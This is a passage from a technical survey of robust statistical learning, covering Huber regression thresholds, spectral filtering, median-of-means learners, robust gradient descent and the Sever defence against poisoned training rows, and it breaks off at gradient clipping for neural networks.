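The traditional choice is a fixed multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the noise. A small T costs precision when the noise is normal, because it cuts off ordinary residuals. As *Bayesian X-Learner* recounts, T = 1.345σ is 95% efficient on normal noise, meaning that it is as precise as least squares on 95% of the rows. At T = 0.5σ this falls to 79%, and for absolute loss it is 64%. Huber also found the threshold T = kσ with the smallest worst-case variance when a fraction ε of the noise comes from an arbitrary symmetric distribution. It solves

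φ(k)/k − (1 − Φ(k)) = ε/(2(1 − ε)),

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. This gives T = 1.4σ for ε = 5% and 0.55σ for ε = 40%.

If the noise is skewed, a fixed threshold causes a bias that more data does not remove. Suppose the labels are waiting times with an exponential distribution of mean 1, and the model predicts a constant. As the data grows, least squares converges to 1, Huber loss with T = 1.345 to 0.89, and absolute loss to the median, 0.69. The Huber bias of 0.11 exceeds the typical sampling error once there are more than about 90 rows. In a regression with an intercept, skewed noise biases only the intercept if it is independent of the features. If it depends on them, it can bias the slopes too. For example, if y is a positive x times an exponential factor with mean 2, least squares converges to a slope of 2 and absolute loss to 1.39.

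Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, therefore let the threshold grow with the number of rows. If the noise has variance σ², the bias is at most of order σ²/T. A larger T reduces it but lets a single row pull harder, which adds a random error of order T·log(1/δ)/n. The two are equal at

T = σ√(n/log(1/δ)),

where both are σ√(log(1/δ)/n), the sub-Gaussian rate for a single number. For d features, Sun and colleagues replace log(1/δ) with t = log((2d + 1)/δ). If the features are bounded and n is at least of order d²t, the error in the coefficients is then at most of order σ√(dt/n) except with probability δ.

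With ten features and δ = 0.001, T is about 10σ for 1,000 rows and 100σ for 100,000 rows. By Chebyshev's inequality, we should expect noise beyond the threshold in at most about ten rows in either case. The method is therefore almost the same as least squares, and just as precise in large samples. Catoni's estimator uses a similar scale, 8.2σ for 1,000 rows at the same δ. *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025) points out that Catoni's tuning parameter controls the same trade-off between bias and robustness.

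A growing threshold T is the wrong choice when labels are corrupted. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong in the same direction, each can contribute a gradient of up to T, and together they shift a constant prediction by about εT. With ε = 1% and T = 100σ, the shift is about σ. Balancing εT against the bias σ²/T gives T = σ/√ε and an error of order σ√ε, the best possible when we only know the variance. For ε = 1%, the threshold should therefore stop growing at about 10σ. If the noise is known to be symmetric, there is no bias to balance, and T = 1.345σ reduces the shift to about 0.017σ for the same ε.

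In practice σ is unknown. Sun and colleagues start from the standard deviation of the labels and choose a multiplier by cross-validation. This works for moderately heavy tails but is risky with corrupted labels. In the ten-row example, the single wrong label raises the standard deviation from 5.7 to 57. Pensia and colleagues suggest fitting half of the rows with absolute loss, which has no threshold, and setting T to twice a high quantile of the residuals on the other half. A rough first fit is enough because T only has to be right up to a constant factor.

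For regression with a penalty on large coefficients, *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) gives a method that needs an estimate of the noise level, but whose penalty does not depend on other unknown quantities. However, *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025) reports no practical rule for finding the best threshold.

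Absolute loss avoids this choice, provided that the median is an acceptable target and the features are bounded. Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions*, proved that if feature vectors have length at most D and coefficient vectors have length at most B, then ERM with absolute loss has an excess risk of at most

(4BD/√n)(1 + √(½ log(1/δ)))

except with probability δ. Here risk means expected absolute loss. The bound requires nothing of the labels, because changing the coefficients changes a row's absolute loss by at most the change in its prediction, whatever its label is. It does grow in proportion to D. One feature vector that is ten times longer than the rest makes the guarantee ten times weaker, even if the row is genuine.

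For heavy-tailed features, Zhang and Zhou apply Catoni's logarithmic function to each row's absolute loss. This gives an excess risk of order √(d log n/n) if the features and residuals have finite second moments. The resulting problem is not convex, and they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

### Shrinking or removing rows with extreme features

A simple remedy for extreme features is to shrink the rows that have them. *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* multiplies each row's features and label by min(1, b/‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector and b is a constant. With b = 10, the ten good rows stay the same and (100, 0) becomes (10, 0). Under the Huber loss with threshold 1, that row's contribution to the gradient is now at most 10 in magnitude, and the fitted slope is 1.974. A correct row (100, 200) becomes (10, 20), which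 still fits a slope of 2 but has less weight.

Sun and colleagues instead cut off each feature value at a fixed size and leave the label unchanged. This turns the correct row (100, 200) into (10, 200), which looks like a row with a wrong label, but the Huber loss limits its effect on the fit, and the slope is 2.026. They prove an error of order s√(log d/n) when only s of the d coefficients are nonzero and the features and noise have finite fourth moments. The feature cutoff and the Huber threshold then both grow as n^(1/4), more slowly than the √n that suits light-tailed features.

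Neither remedy is reliable in many dimensions, where planted rows of ordinary length can do serious damage by all pointing in one direction. The spectral filter looks for exactly this. Pensia and colleagues combine it with the Huber loss as follows:

1. Pair up the rows at random, subtract one row of each pair from the other, and divide the differences by √2.
2. Run the spectral filter on the features of these differences, ignoring the labels.
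3. Fit the remaining differences with the Huber loss.

The subtraction makes the noise symmetric, so a fixed Huber threshold no longer causes bias. It also halves the number of rows, can double the corruption fraction, and removes the intercept, which then needs a separate estimate.

After filtering, the average of (vᵀx)² is at most some constant U in every direction v of length 1. If a fraction ε of the remaining rows is bad, each pulls in direction v with a force of at most T|vᵀx|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their contribution to the average pull is at most

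T√(εU).

With T of order σ, this gives an error of order σ√ε. If the covariance of the clean features is known, the filter can compare the variance in each direction with its correct value. When the features also have fourth moments, a fraction ε of the rows can then account for only about √ε of the variance in any direction. Replacing U with √ε reduces the error to order σε^(3/4).

In the ten-row example, if a filter removes (100, 0), minimising the Huber loss gives a slope of exactly 2. The filter would also remove the correct row (100, 200), which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the filter does not use the label. This holds only if the linear model is correct at extreme x. In the earlier population where y levels off at 20, the slope with the smallest risk was 1.63, but a fit without the extreme rows would give 2.

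Pensia and colleagues assume that:

- the clean features have mean zero and a known covariance, or an unknown one with variance between ½ and 2 in every direction;
- their fourth moment in each direction is at most a known constant times the squared variance;
- the noise is independent of the features;
- the user knows an upper limit on ε, which must be below some small constant.

On clean heavy-tailed data with at least on the order of d log d rows, the error then has the sub-Gaussian rate σ(√(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n)). The following table gives the order of the error on corrupted data, in units of σ and without constant factors. The last column is for 10,000 rows, 40 features, ε = 1% and δ = 0.001.

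| Fit after filtering | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, known covariance | √(d log d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + ε^(3/4) | 0.18 |
| Huber, unknown covariance | √(d log d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + √ε | 0.25 |
| Least trimmed squares, noise with fourth moments | (d log d/n + ε + log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4) | 0.40 |
| Absolute loss | constant | 1 |

The bounds for the last two methods may be pessimistic. Pensia and colleagues do not know whether least trimmed squares is less accurate or their analysis is too loose. Either fit can serve as a first estimate β₁. If the features have identity covariance, the mean of the vector β₁ + (y − xᵀβ₁)x is the true coefficient vector, so a robust mean of these vectors over the rows gives a better estimate. When β₁ comes from separate data, the error of this second estimate is of order σ(√(d/n) + √ε + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

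Pensia and colleagues tested the filter on the same simulated clean and corrupted data, on which least squares had errors of up to 37 and 150 respectively. On the clean data, removing ten of the 200 rows made both Huber regression and least trimmed squares more accurate, especially in the worst runs, and Huber regression was the more accurate of the two after filtering. On the corrupted data, where 10% of the rows were bad, removing 30 rows again improved both methods substantially. Without the filter, the error of least trimmed squares reached 16, although the true coefficient vector has length 1.

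Neither data set had finite fourth moments, so the filter helped even outside its assumptions. But the attack was easy to detect, because the planted feature vectors have length 63 and genuine ones typically have length about 4. Deleting the longest rows would probably have worked too. A harder test would use planted rows of ordinary length.

### Prediction without assumptions about the features

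Some features do not satisfy any useful moment condition. *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression* (Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) studies whether a predictor trained on clean data can perform nearly as well as the best linear model when we assume nothing about the features and only that E(Y² | X) is at most m².

No method that returns a linear model can guarantee this. For any such method there is a distribution on which its expected excess risk is of order m², no better than always predicting zero. In one of the paper's examples, each of the n training rows is (1, m) with probability 1 − 1/n and (√n, 0) with probability 1/n. The best slope is about m/2, with a risk of about m²/2. But about 37% of training sets contain no row of the second kind, and least squares then returns a slope of m. Its squared error on a new row with x = √n is nm², and because such rows have probability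 1/n, they add m² to the risk.

The obvious correction is to clip the predictions at ±m. The clipped predictor is no longer linear, and Mourtada and colleagues proved that its expected excess risk is at most 8m²d/(n + 1). When the training set has no row of the second kind, the clipped predictor has almost no error and beats the best linear model.

This guarantee holds only on average. In about 2% of training sets, four or more rows have x = √n. The fitted slope is then at most m/5, and the excess risk is at least 0.1m². This percentage does not fall as n grows, because the example changes with n. The expected excess risk stays small only because the cut-off model beats the best linear model on most other training sets, which does not help someone who trains once and gets an unlucky set.

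Mourtada and colleagues constructed another method, which combines cut-off predictions with median-of-means comparisons between models. Its excess risk is at most of order

m²(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n

except with probability δ, but no efficient algorithm for it is known. They also proved that m² cannot be replaced by the variance of the noise. Without assumptions about the features, prediction can be hard even when the labels contain no noise.

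### Noise without a variance

Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, studied noise so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. They assume that for some α between 1 and 2, the noise has mean zero and a moment of order α of at most ν, whatever the features are. Its distribution may otherwise depend on the features. Their algorithm turns any regression method for finite variance into one for infinite variance:

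1. Fit several blocks of rows with absolute loss. Keep the fit with the smallest median loss over a set of fresh blocks.
2. Compute the residuals of the current fit on another fresh block, and choose a threshold that only a small fraction q of them exceed.
3. On a further fresh block, replace every residual above the threshold with zero.
4. Fit these residuals to the features with the finite-variance method, and add the resulting coefficients to the current ones.
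5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about log₂ n times, then once more with larger blocks.

The user does not need to know α or ν. Setting a fraction q of the residuals to zero causes a bias of order ν^(1/α)·q^((α−1)/α). It also makes the variance finite, and the finite-variance method then has a random error of the same order if q is about (d + log(1/δ))/n. This choice of q does not depend on α or ν, and the data determine the corresponding threshold. The error is at most of order

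ν^(1/α) · ((d + log(1/δ))/n)^((α−1)/α)

except with probability δ, where error means the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and the true linear model on fresh rows.

For α = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as many rows, as it does for a mean. With ten features and δ = 0.001, the last factor is 0.12 for 10,000 rows and 0.06 for 80,000. For α = 1.2 the exponent is 1/6, and halving the error takes 64 times as many rows.

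Tajdini and colleagues proved that no method can have a better rate. In their example, each row has only one nonzero feature, and its label is zero except with probability d/(4n). The rare nonzero labels are large and reveal the sign of that feature's coefficient. About 78% of training sets contain no nonzero label for a given coefficient, and a method can then only guess its sign. Every method therefore has an error of at least ⅛ν^(1/α)(d/n)^((α−1)/α) with probability at least 1/6 for some choice of signs. A separate argument with a single unknown coefficient gives the term with log(1/δ).

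The upper bound also requires a minimum number of rows, which depends on K, the largest fourth moment of the features in any direction of unit variance. K is 3 for normal features, but it can equal d when only one feature is nonzero in each row. For α = 1.5, n must be at least of order K³(d + log(1/δ)), up to logarithmic factors, and must also satisfy the requirements of the finite-variance method. The power of K increases as α approaches 1. The explicit constants in the proof are too large to use in practice, because they would require more than 10³⁶ rows at α = 1.5.

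The method does work on much smaller samples. In simulations with 2,000 rows, eight features and skewed Pareto noise, it had smaller errors than least squares and adaptive Huber regression, and the advantage grew as the tails became heavier. It also did better than a version that was given α and ν. But the comparison used 200 repetitions and a failure probability of 13%, so it provides little evidence about rare failures.

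The slow rate can be avoided when the noise is independent of the features. In that case, the filtered Huber method of Pensia and colleagues estimates the slopes with an error that shrinks as 1/√n on clean data, even when the noise has no finite mean. Subtracting one row from another in each pair makes the noise symmetric, and the threshold depends on a quantile of the noise rather than its moments. But predicting the mean label also requires estimating the intercept, which is again a problem of estimating a mean without a finite variance.

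Tajdini and colleagues compare the guarantees of the main methods for clean heavy-tailed data. The following table is based on their comparison, and "efficient" means that the running time is polynomial in the number of rows and features.

| Method | Features | Can the noise variance be infinite? | Efficient? | Best possible rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Huber (Sun and colleagues) | Light tails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
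| Median-of-means tournaments and trimmed means | Weak moment conditions | No | No | Yes |
| Spectral and semidefinite methods | Bounded fourth moments or stronger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filtered Huber (Pensia and colleagues) | Bounded fourth moments | Yes, if independent of the features | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution-free prediction (Mourtada and colleagues) | Any | No | No | Unknown, within a factor log(n/d) |
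| Robust mean for each coordinate | Finite covariance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tajdini and colleagues, efficient version | Bounded fourth moments or stronger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tajdini and colleagues, general version | Finite fourth moments | Yes | No | Yes |

Four of these methods are efficient and optimal, but under different conditions. Adaptive Huber regression needs light-tailed features and some knowledge of the noise moments. The filtered Huber method needs noise that is independent of the features. Some of the spectral and semidefinite methods allow dependent noise but require its variance to be finite, and Pensia and colleagues consider the large semidefinite program in one of them impractical. The efficient version of Tajdini and colleagues' method uses such a method as a subroutine, so it has the same practical limits. Of the four, only the filtered Huber method has a guarantee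 here for rows whose features and labels are both corrupted.

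## General learners: robust estimates of the loss or of its gradient

The Huber loss and the feature filter both rely on the form of linear regression, in which a row's pull on the fit is its residual times its features. Classifiers, clustering methods and nonlinear models need more general methods. One option is to replace the average loss, which ERM uses to rank models, with a robust estimate. Another is to keep the loss and use a robust estimate only for its average gradient. Robust losses have the sharper theory, but the resulting models are often impossible to compute. Robust gradients work with ordinary training software.

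### Minimising Catoni's estimate of the loss

Brownlees and colleagues compute Catoni's estimate of the expected loss for each model and choose the model with the lowest estimate. As with ERM, this tends to select models whose estimates are too low by chance, so the estimate has to be accurate for all models at once. The chosen model's excess risk is at most twice the largest estimation error in the class.

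For a finite class, a union bound is enough to control the estimation error for all candidates at once. In the earlier search over 17 trillion candidates with 1,000 rows, the largest error was 0.27 standard deviations of the loss, so the excess risk is at most twice that, or 0.54 standard deviations.

An infinite class requires chaining, which approximates the class by finer and finer grids of models, bounds the error on the coarsest grid, and adds up the errors made in moving from each grid to the next. This is easy for averages, because the difference between two average losses is the average of the differences. Catoni's estimate lacks this property, so Brownlees and colleagues fix a trial value y and study the sum of ψ((loss − y)/T) over the rows. This is an ordinary sum, and ψ never has a slope above 1, so two models with similar losses have similar sums.

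The method needs a known upper bound v on the variance of the loss that holds for every model in the class. With absolute loss and bounded predictions, a bound on the second moment of the labels gives such a v. Squared loss requires a bound on the labels' fourth moment, which rules out labels with a tail exponent of 3. The guarantee for squared loss also contains a term that grows as a power of 1/δ, though this term shrinks faster than 1/√n.

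In simulations, the method helped even where this assumption failed. Brownlees and colleagues fitted five strongly correlated features to labels with Pareto noise, repeating each setting 1,000 times. With 1,000 rows, the excess risk of least squares was 2.4 times that of the Catoni method at a tail exponent of 2.01 and 1.6 times at 3.01, while the two risks were almost equal at 6.01. With 50 rows and an exponent of 2.01, the ratio was 40.

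The same approach works for k-means clustering, which represents the data by k centres and takes the distance from each row to its nearest centre as the loss. Brownlees and colleagues proved that minimising Catoni's estimate gives an excess loss of order 1/√n when the rows have only a finite variance, if the user can bound that variance and the size of the centres. In their simulation with 1,000 rows, ordinary k-means had more than 100 times the excess loss of the robust version at an exponent of 2.01, but only 13% more at 4.01.

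Because ψ flattens out, Catoni's estimate is generally not a convex function of the model's parameters, even when the loss is convex. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* that the method comes without a practical algorithm for computing the minimiser.

### Median-of-means tournaments

A learner can estimate the difference between two models' losses on the same rows, rather than each loss separately. With squared loss, the squared noise cancels in this difference, so the labels no longer need a finite fourth moment.

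Lugosi and Mendelson's median-of-means tournaments compare two models by applying median-of-means with K blocks to the difference in their losses, and the sign of the result decides which model wins. The best model in the class, f*, should lose only to models that make nearly the same predictions. The tournament therefore measures, for each model, how far apart the predictions of the models that beat it are, and chooses the model for which this spread is smallest.

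Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust Machine Learning by Median-of-Means*, explain that nobody can run such a tournament because it requires the spread for every model in the class, and even linear regression has infinitely many models. Hsu and Sabato's median-of-means method is easy to compute, but Prasad and colleagues report that it performs poorly in practice.

### The minmax median-of-means learner

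Lecué and Lerasle replace the tournament with a simpler rule. The excess risk of a model f is the largest value of R(f) − R(g) over all rivals g, and f* minimises it. They estimate each difference by median-of-means and choose

f̂ = the f that minimises max over g of MOM(loss of f − loss of g),

where MOM is the median-of-means estimate. With one block, this is ERM.

With three or more blocks, comparing two models by the median of their loss differences can favour a different model from comparing their median losses. Suppose model A has average losses of 2, 4 and 10 on three blocks, and model B has 5, 3 and 9. A has the lower median loss, 4 against 5. But B has the lower loss on two of the three blocks, so the median of the differences favours B.

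The proof shows that, with high probability, every model far from f* is estimated to have a clearly higher loss than f*, and no model is estimated to have a clearly lower one. A model far from f* then has a larger maximum than f* does, so the rule cannot choose it. Both statements have to hold for all models at once, since a badly wrong estimate for a single model could give f* a large maximum.

Lecué and Lerasle assume that the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its models. They also assume that the noise has finite variance whatever the features are, or satisfies a similar moment condition. Finally, they require a constant θ such that, for every model, the root-mean-square difference between its predictions and those of f* is at most θ times the average absolute difference. This last condition excludes features that have unit variance but are zero in almost every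 sample. The corrupted rows can have arbitrary features and labels.

The number of blocks, K, must be at least eight times the number of corrupted rows, and for linear regression it must also be at least of order d. The excess risk is then of order σ²K/n, so a fraction ε of corrupted rows adds about σ²ε. The failure probability falls exponentially as K grows.

The constants in the theorem are too large for most data sets. For linear regression with normal features, θ is 1.25, so the theorem holds only if at most about one row in 1,200 is corrupted. Guaranteeing a failure probability of 0.001 requires roughly 10,900 blocks and 1.6 million rows.

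### Training on the median block

Unlike a tournament, the minmax rule suggests an algorithm. It trains a model and a rival together:

1. Split the rows into K blocks at random.
2. On each block, compute the average loss of the model minus that of the rival, and find the block with the median difference.
3. Change the model by one gradient step that lowers its loss on that block.
4. Split the rows again, find the new median block, and improve the rival in the same way.
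5. Repeat until both stop changing.

A block with a grossly wrong row usually has an extreme difference, so the algorithm seldom trains on it. Lecué and Lerasle found that with fixed blocks, the algorithm could settle on a poor solution that suited one block and then jump to another. The error fell faster and more smoothly when new blocks were drawn at random at each step. Their guarantee is for the exact minmax solution, but the evidence that the algorithm gets close to it comes from simulations.

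Counting how often the algorithm puts each row in the median block is also a way to look for bad rows. In a test with 200 rows, the four with huge wrong labels were never in the median block in 5,000 iterations. More subtle corruption may not produce an extreme block, so the count can miss it.

Lecué and Lerasle applied the method to the LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients so that most of them become zero. If only s of the d coefficients matter, the median-of-means version has a coefficient error of order

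σ√(s log(ed/s)/n),

where e is 2.718. This is the best possible order, and up to a constant multiple of s·log(ed/s) corrupted rows do not change it. The failure probability is exponentially small in the same quantity. The result requires slightly more than two moments of the noise, but each feature needs about log d moments that grow no faster than those of a normal variable. For the ordinary LASSO with equally heavy noise, the guaranteed failure probability falls only as a power of n, and a single wrong row can ruin the fit. In a simulation with 200 rows and 500 features, one such row raised its coefficient error from nearly zero to about 550.

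The number of corrupted rows is usually unknown, so K has to be chosen from the data. Ordinary cross-validation is unsafe because a bad row in the held-out data can determine the result. Lecué and Lerasle instead compute a median-of-means loss on each held-out part and take the median over the parts. In their simulations, this method selected K = 1, the ordinary LASSO, when the data were clean, and larger values as they added corrupted rows.

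### Robust gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers the average loss by moving the parameters w a small step against the average gradient. The gradient of the risk at w is the mean of the gradients of the individual rows' losses, so estimating it is a problem of estimating a mean vector. Prasad and colleagues therefore leave the loss alone and make each step robust:

1. Take a fresh batch of rows and compute the gradient of each row's loss at the current w.
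2. Estimate the mean of these gradients with a robust method.
3. Move w a fixed step against the estimate. If this takes w outside the allowed region, move it to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

For heavy tails, they use the geometric median of block averages. For corrupted rows, they use a method that repeatedly splits the space into directions of high and low variance. It takes the ordinary mean in the low-variance directions, where corruption can do little harm, and continues splitting the rest. (Gradient clipping, common in neural network training, instead limits the length of gradients.)

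Their convergence proof assumes that the curvature of the risk lies between m and M in every direction, with m above zero. Let Δ be the distance from w to the best parameters, and suppose that the estimated gradient is wrong by at most uΔ + t. With a step size of 2/(m + M), an exact gradient step multiplies Δ by at most (M − m)/(M + m). The error in the gradient adds at most 2(uΔ + t)/(m + M). If u is smaller than m, Δ therefore shrinks until it is at most about

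t/(m − u).

For example, with m = 1, M = 3 and u = 0.2, each step multiplies Δ by at most 0.6 and adds at most 0.5t. After 20 steps, less than 0.004% of the initial distance remains, and the final error is at most about 1.25t.

The fresh batches make the proof much easier. Because the current w does not depend on the new rows, the estimate has to be accurate only at the points the algorithm reaches, not for all models at once. However, splitting 10,000 rows across 20 steps leaves only 500 rows for each step. Prasad and colleagues regard the splitting as a convenience for the theory and expect that a more complex proof would avoid it.

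In linear regression, the gradient of a row is x(xᵀ(w − w*) − z), where w* is the true coefficient vector and z is the noise. The gradients vary more when w is far from w*, so the error includes the term uΔ. For u to stay below m, the corruption fraction ε can be at most of order (m/M)²/log d. If the features have ten times more variance in one direction than in another, the method tolerates only about a hundredth as much corruption as it would with equal variances. In logistic regression, the factor multiplying x always lies between −1 and 1, so u is zero and ε only has to be below a constant. However, the parameters must stay in a bounded region, because the curvature of the logistic loss approaches zero as they grow.

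For linear regression with many rows, the coefficient error under Huber contamination is of order σ√(ε log d) if the features have eight moments and the noise has four. The log d factor comes from the mean estimator used, and a better estimator would remove it. For clean heavy-tailed data, four moments of the features and two of the noise are enough for an error of order σ√(d log(1/δ)/n), apart from the increase caused by splitting the rows. As in estimating any mean vector, the geometric median does not reach the sub-Gaussian rate.

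In simulations of linear regression with 10% corruption, Prasad and colleagues increased the number of features and rows together so that the sampling error stayed small. Their method's error stayed near 0.1 as the number of features grew, while the errors of least squares, the Huber loss and a method that repeatedly drops the rows with the largest residuals increased. In a similar test of classification with many features, logistic regression got nearly every clean test label wrong.

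They also tested the method on photographs of faces with ten square blocks of pixels covered, up to 28% of each image. The task was to rebuild each face as a combination of 20 standard face patterns, with each pixel serving as a row. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the method had a typical error of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for a robust method designed for this task and 0.21 for least squares. The best possible error with these patterns was 0.05. This corruption was easier to handle because covering pixels changed only the labels.

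With heavy-tailed noise, their method had a lower average error than least squares, the LASSO and the method of Hsu and Sabato. But they averaged over only 20 repetitions, too few to show how often a rare large error occurs.

The user has to supply ε and δ. To choose between models fitted with different settings, Prasad and colleagues compare them in pairs on held-out rows. They measure the fraction of rows to which the first model assigns a higher probability density than the second, and prefer the model whose prediction of this fraction is closer to the observed value. Changing one row changes the observed fraction by at most 1/n, so a few bad rows have little effect. In their simulations, choosing the settings this way worked about as well as knowing ε.

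### Sever

Robust gradient descent runs a robust estimator over the data at every step, which is slow when training takes thousands of steps. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, apply the spectral filter only after training has finished:

1. Fit the model to the current rows with any standard learner.
2. Compute the gradient of each row's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
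3. Put these centred gradients in a matrix with one row per training row, and compute its top singular vector. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each row by the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the average score is below a threshold, stop and return the model. Otherwise, remove high-scoring rows with the spectral filter's random cutoff, and go back to step 1.

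The ten-row example shows how Sever differs from a check on residuals. After we add (100, 0) to the ten rows with y = 2x, the fitted slope is 0.074 and the bad row's residual is only −7.4. But its gradient, which is the residual times x, has size about 741, while the largest gradient of a good row is 193. Its score is therefore about 15 times any other row's, and removing it restores the slope to 2. If the added row is instead the correct (100, 200), its gradient is zero and Sever keeps it, whereas the feature filter removes it.

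At the fitted parameters, the average gradient over all the rows is approximately zero. If the fit is poor, the gradients of the good rows have an average g far from zero, which the bad rows must cancel. To shift any mean by g, a fraction ε of the rows must add about g²/ε to the variance in that direction. So if the variance of the gradients is of order σ² in every direction, g is at most of order σ√ε, and the average gradient over the good rows alone is also nearly zero at this fit.

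### Conditions and guarantee

Sever's guarantee covers strong contamination. It requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n good rows that satisfies two conditions at every parameter vector the learner might return:

- the variance of the good rows' gradients is at most σ² in every direction;
- their average gradient is within σ√ε of the gradient of the true risk.

Unlike robust gradient descent with fresh batches, Sever needs accurate estimates for all models at once, and the same set of good rows has to work for all of them. Extreme but genuine rows can violate the variance condition, so the theorem allows only moderately heavy tails.

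Under these conditions, Sever returns a nearly stationary point of the risk with probability at least 0.9. At such a point, small changes to the parameters lower the risk at a rate of at most order σ√ε plus the learner's own error. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For a nonconvex loss, however, a stationary point may still be a poor model.

If the risk is convex, the bound on the slope also bounds the excess risk. When the parameters lie within a region of radius r, the best model is at most 2r away, so the risk can fall by at most 2r times the slope. If the curvature is also at least m in every direction, a small slope means the best model is close, and the bound on the excess risk then depends on the square of the slope. The table below ignores constants, logarithmic factors and the learner's own error. Its last column takes ε = 1%, σ = m = 1 and r = 10.

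| Problem | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth loss | The risk falls at a rate of at most σ√ε in any direction | 0.1 |
| Convex risk | Excess risk rσ√ε | 1 |
| Strongly convex risk, curvature at least m | Excess risk σ²ε/m | 0.01 |
| Hinge or logistic loss | Excess risk ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Linear regression, noise variance 1 | Coefficient error √ε | 0.1 |

Reducing ε from 4% to 1% halves the bound for a convex risk and quarters it for a strongly convex risk. The result for hinge and logistic loss also assumes that the features do not cluster near any plane. This result is weak because the search region has to grow as ε falls.

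The failure probability of 0.1 comes from the random removal of rows, since an unlucky run can remove more good rows than bad ones. The proof shows only that Sever removes at most 11εn rows in total with probability 0.9. With ε = 1%, this could be 11% of the data.

The theory can also require far more data than is available in practice. For linear regression, the proof requires on the order of d⁵/ε² rows. With 410 features (d) and 10% corruption (ε), that is about 10¹⁵ rows, whereas Diakonikolas and colleagues got useful results from about 3,000. For the hinge and logistic losses, the requirement is only of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

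The *Sever* paper also analyses a version of robust gradient descent that runs the filter at every step. This version has the same error of order σ√ε and needs a weaker condition, because the set of good rows can differ between parameter vectors. Diakonikolas and colleagues still prefer Sever in practice because it usually needs only a few runs of the learner and can use software written for the particular problem.

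### Experiments on drug and spam data

In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed a fixed share of the rows in each of a fixed number of rounds, instead of using the random cutoff and stopping rule. They compared Sever with training on all the rows and with methods that removed the rows with the largest loss, the longest gradients or the features farthest from the mean. They also compared it with RANSAC, which fits a model to each of many random subsets of the rows and keeps the best fit. The corrupted rows they added were meant to damage the model without standing out by the usual measures.

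The drug data contained 4,084 rows with 410 features, and the task was to predict protein activity. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, was trained on 3,084 rows and tested on the other 1,000. Each filter ran for four rounds and removed a fraction ε/2 of the rows per round. At 10% corruption, the median squared error over three runs was 1.42 for Sever, 1.51–2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 for training on the clean data.

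Sever's advantage on the drug data appeared only above about 5.5% corruption. At low levels of corruption, every method did better than ordinary training on the uncorrupted data, apparently because the original data contained a few natural outliers that all the filters removed.

The spam data were emails from the Enron corporation, 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing, with 5,116 features. The learner was a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated corrupted rows with an existing poisoning method under 96 settings and recorded each defence's worst result. With 1% corruption, Sever's worst error rate was 7.34%, compared with 13.43–20.48% for the other defences. Sever's rate was still more than double the 3% from training on clean data.

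With 3% corruption and two rounds of filtering, Sever's worst error rate rose to 13.53%. Its error stayed at or below 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks tested, but was much higher on the other six. The hinge loss has a zero gradient for any row that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. Some corrupted rows had zero gradients at first, so Sever could not distinguish them from good rows. After Sever removed other corrupted rows, the refitted model misclassified these rows and their scores became large.

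Adding a third round and removing fewer rows in each round brought the error down to at most 7.4% on all six attacks. But Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, and someone defending a real system would have to choose the number of rounds without that information. The experiments also gave each filter the true corruption fraction and used clean data to set the strength of the penalty, so they probably overstate how well any of the methods would work in practice.

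### Why screening by loss or distance can backfire

In the regression experiments, most of the simpler filters did worse than removing nothing. The corrupted rows had ordinary losses, and their features were no farther from the mean than those of many good rows. The filters therefore removed mostly good rows. If 100 of 1,000 rows are corrupted and a filter removes 200 good ones, the corrupted share rises from 10% to 12.5%.

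Screening by loss can remove the rows that are most needed. Because of masking, good rows can have the largest losses under a bad fit, as in the earlier example with two copies of (100, 0).

Even a small amount of corruption can do large damage. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained support vector machines on simulated data with 500 features, where the error rate without corruption was 5.8%. With 1.5% corruption, the attack that worked best against screening by loss raised that method's error above 30%, while Sever's stayed close to 5.8%. Sever's error was at most 9.05% under the attack that worked best against it.

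Screening rows by the length of their centred gradients is closer to Sever, but it misses corrupted gradients of ordinary length that all point the same way, which Sever detects. Deleting distant rows when estimating a mean vector has the same weakness.

Sever works best when the good gradients have a similar, small variance in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have a few directions with much larger variance. The top singular vector may then align with natural variation among the good rows, so that the filter removes those rows and leaves corruption in another direction. They suggest using a data set known to be clean to learn features with more even variance, but did not test this.

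## Neural networks: clipping, noisy labels and the limits of the theory

Engineers train large neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step draws a small batch of n rows, computes the gradient gᵢ of each row's loss, and moves the parameters w against the average:

w ← w − η · (1/n) Σ gᵢ,

where η is the step size. A long run takes hundreds of thousands of steps, so an error that occurs in one batch out of 1,000 will occur hundreds of times. A large network can also fit every training row, including those with wrong labels.

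Robust gradient descent would replace each average with a robust mean, but most robust means need every row's gradient separately. For a model with a billion parameters and a batch of 512 rows, these gradients take up about two terabytes. The usual safeguard, gradient clipping, needs much less memory.

### Gradient clipping

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ and keeps its direction:

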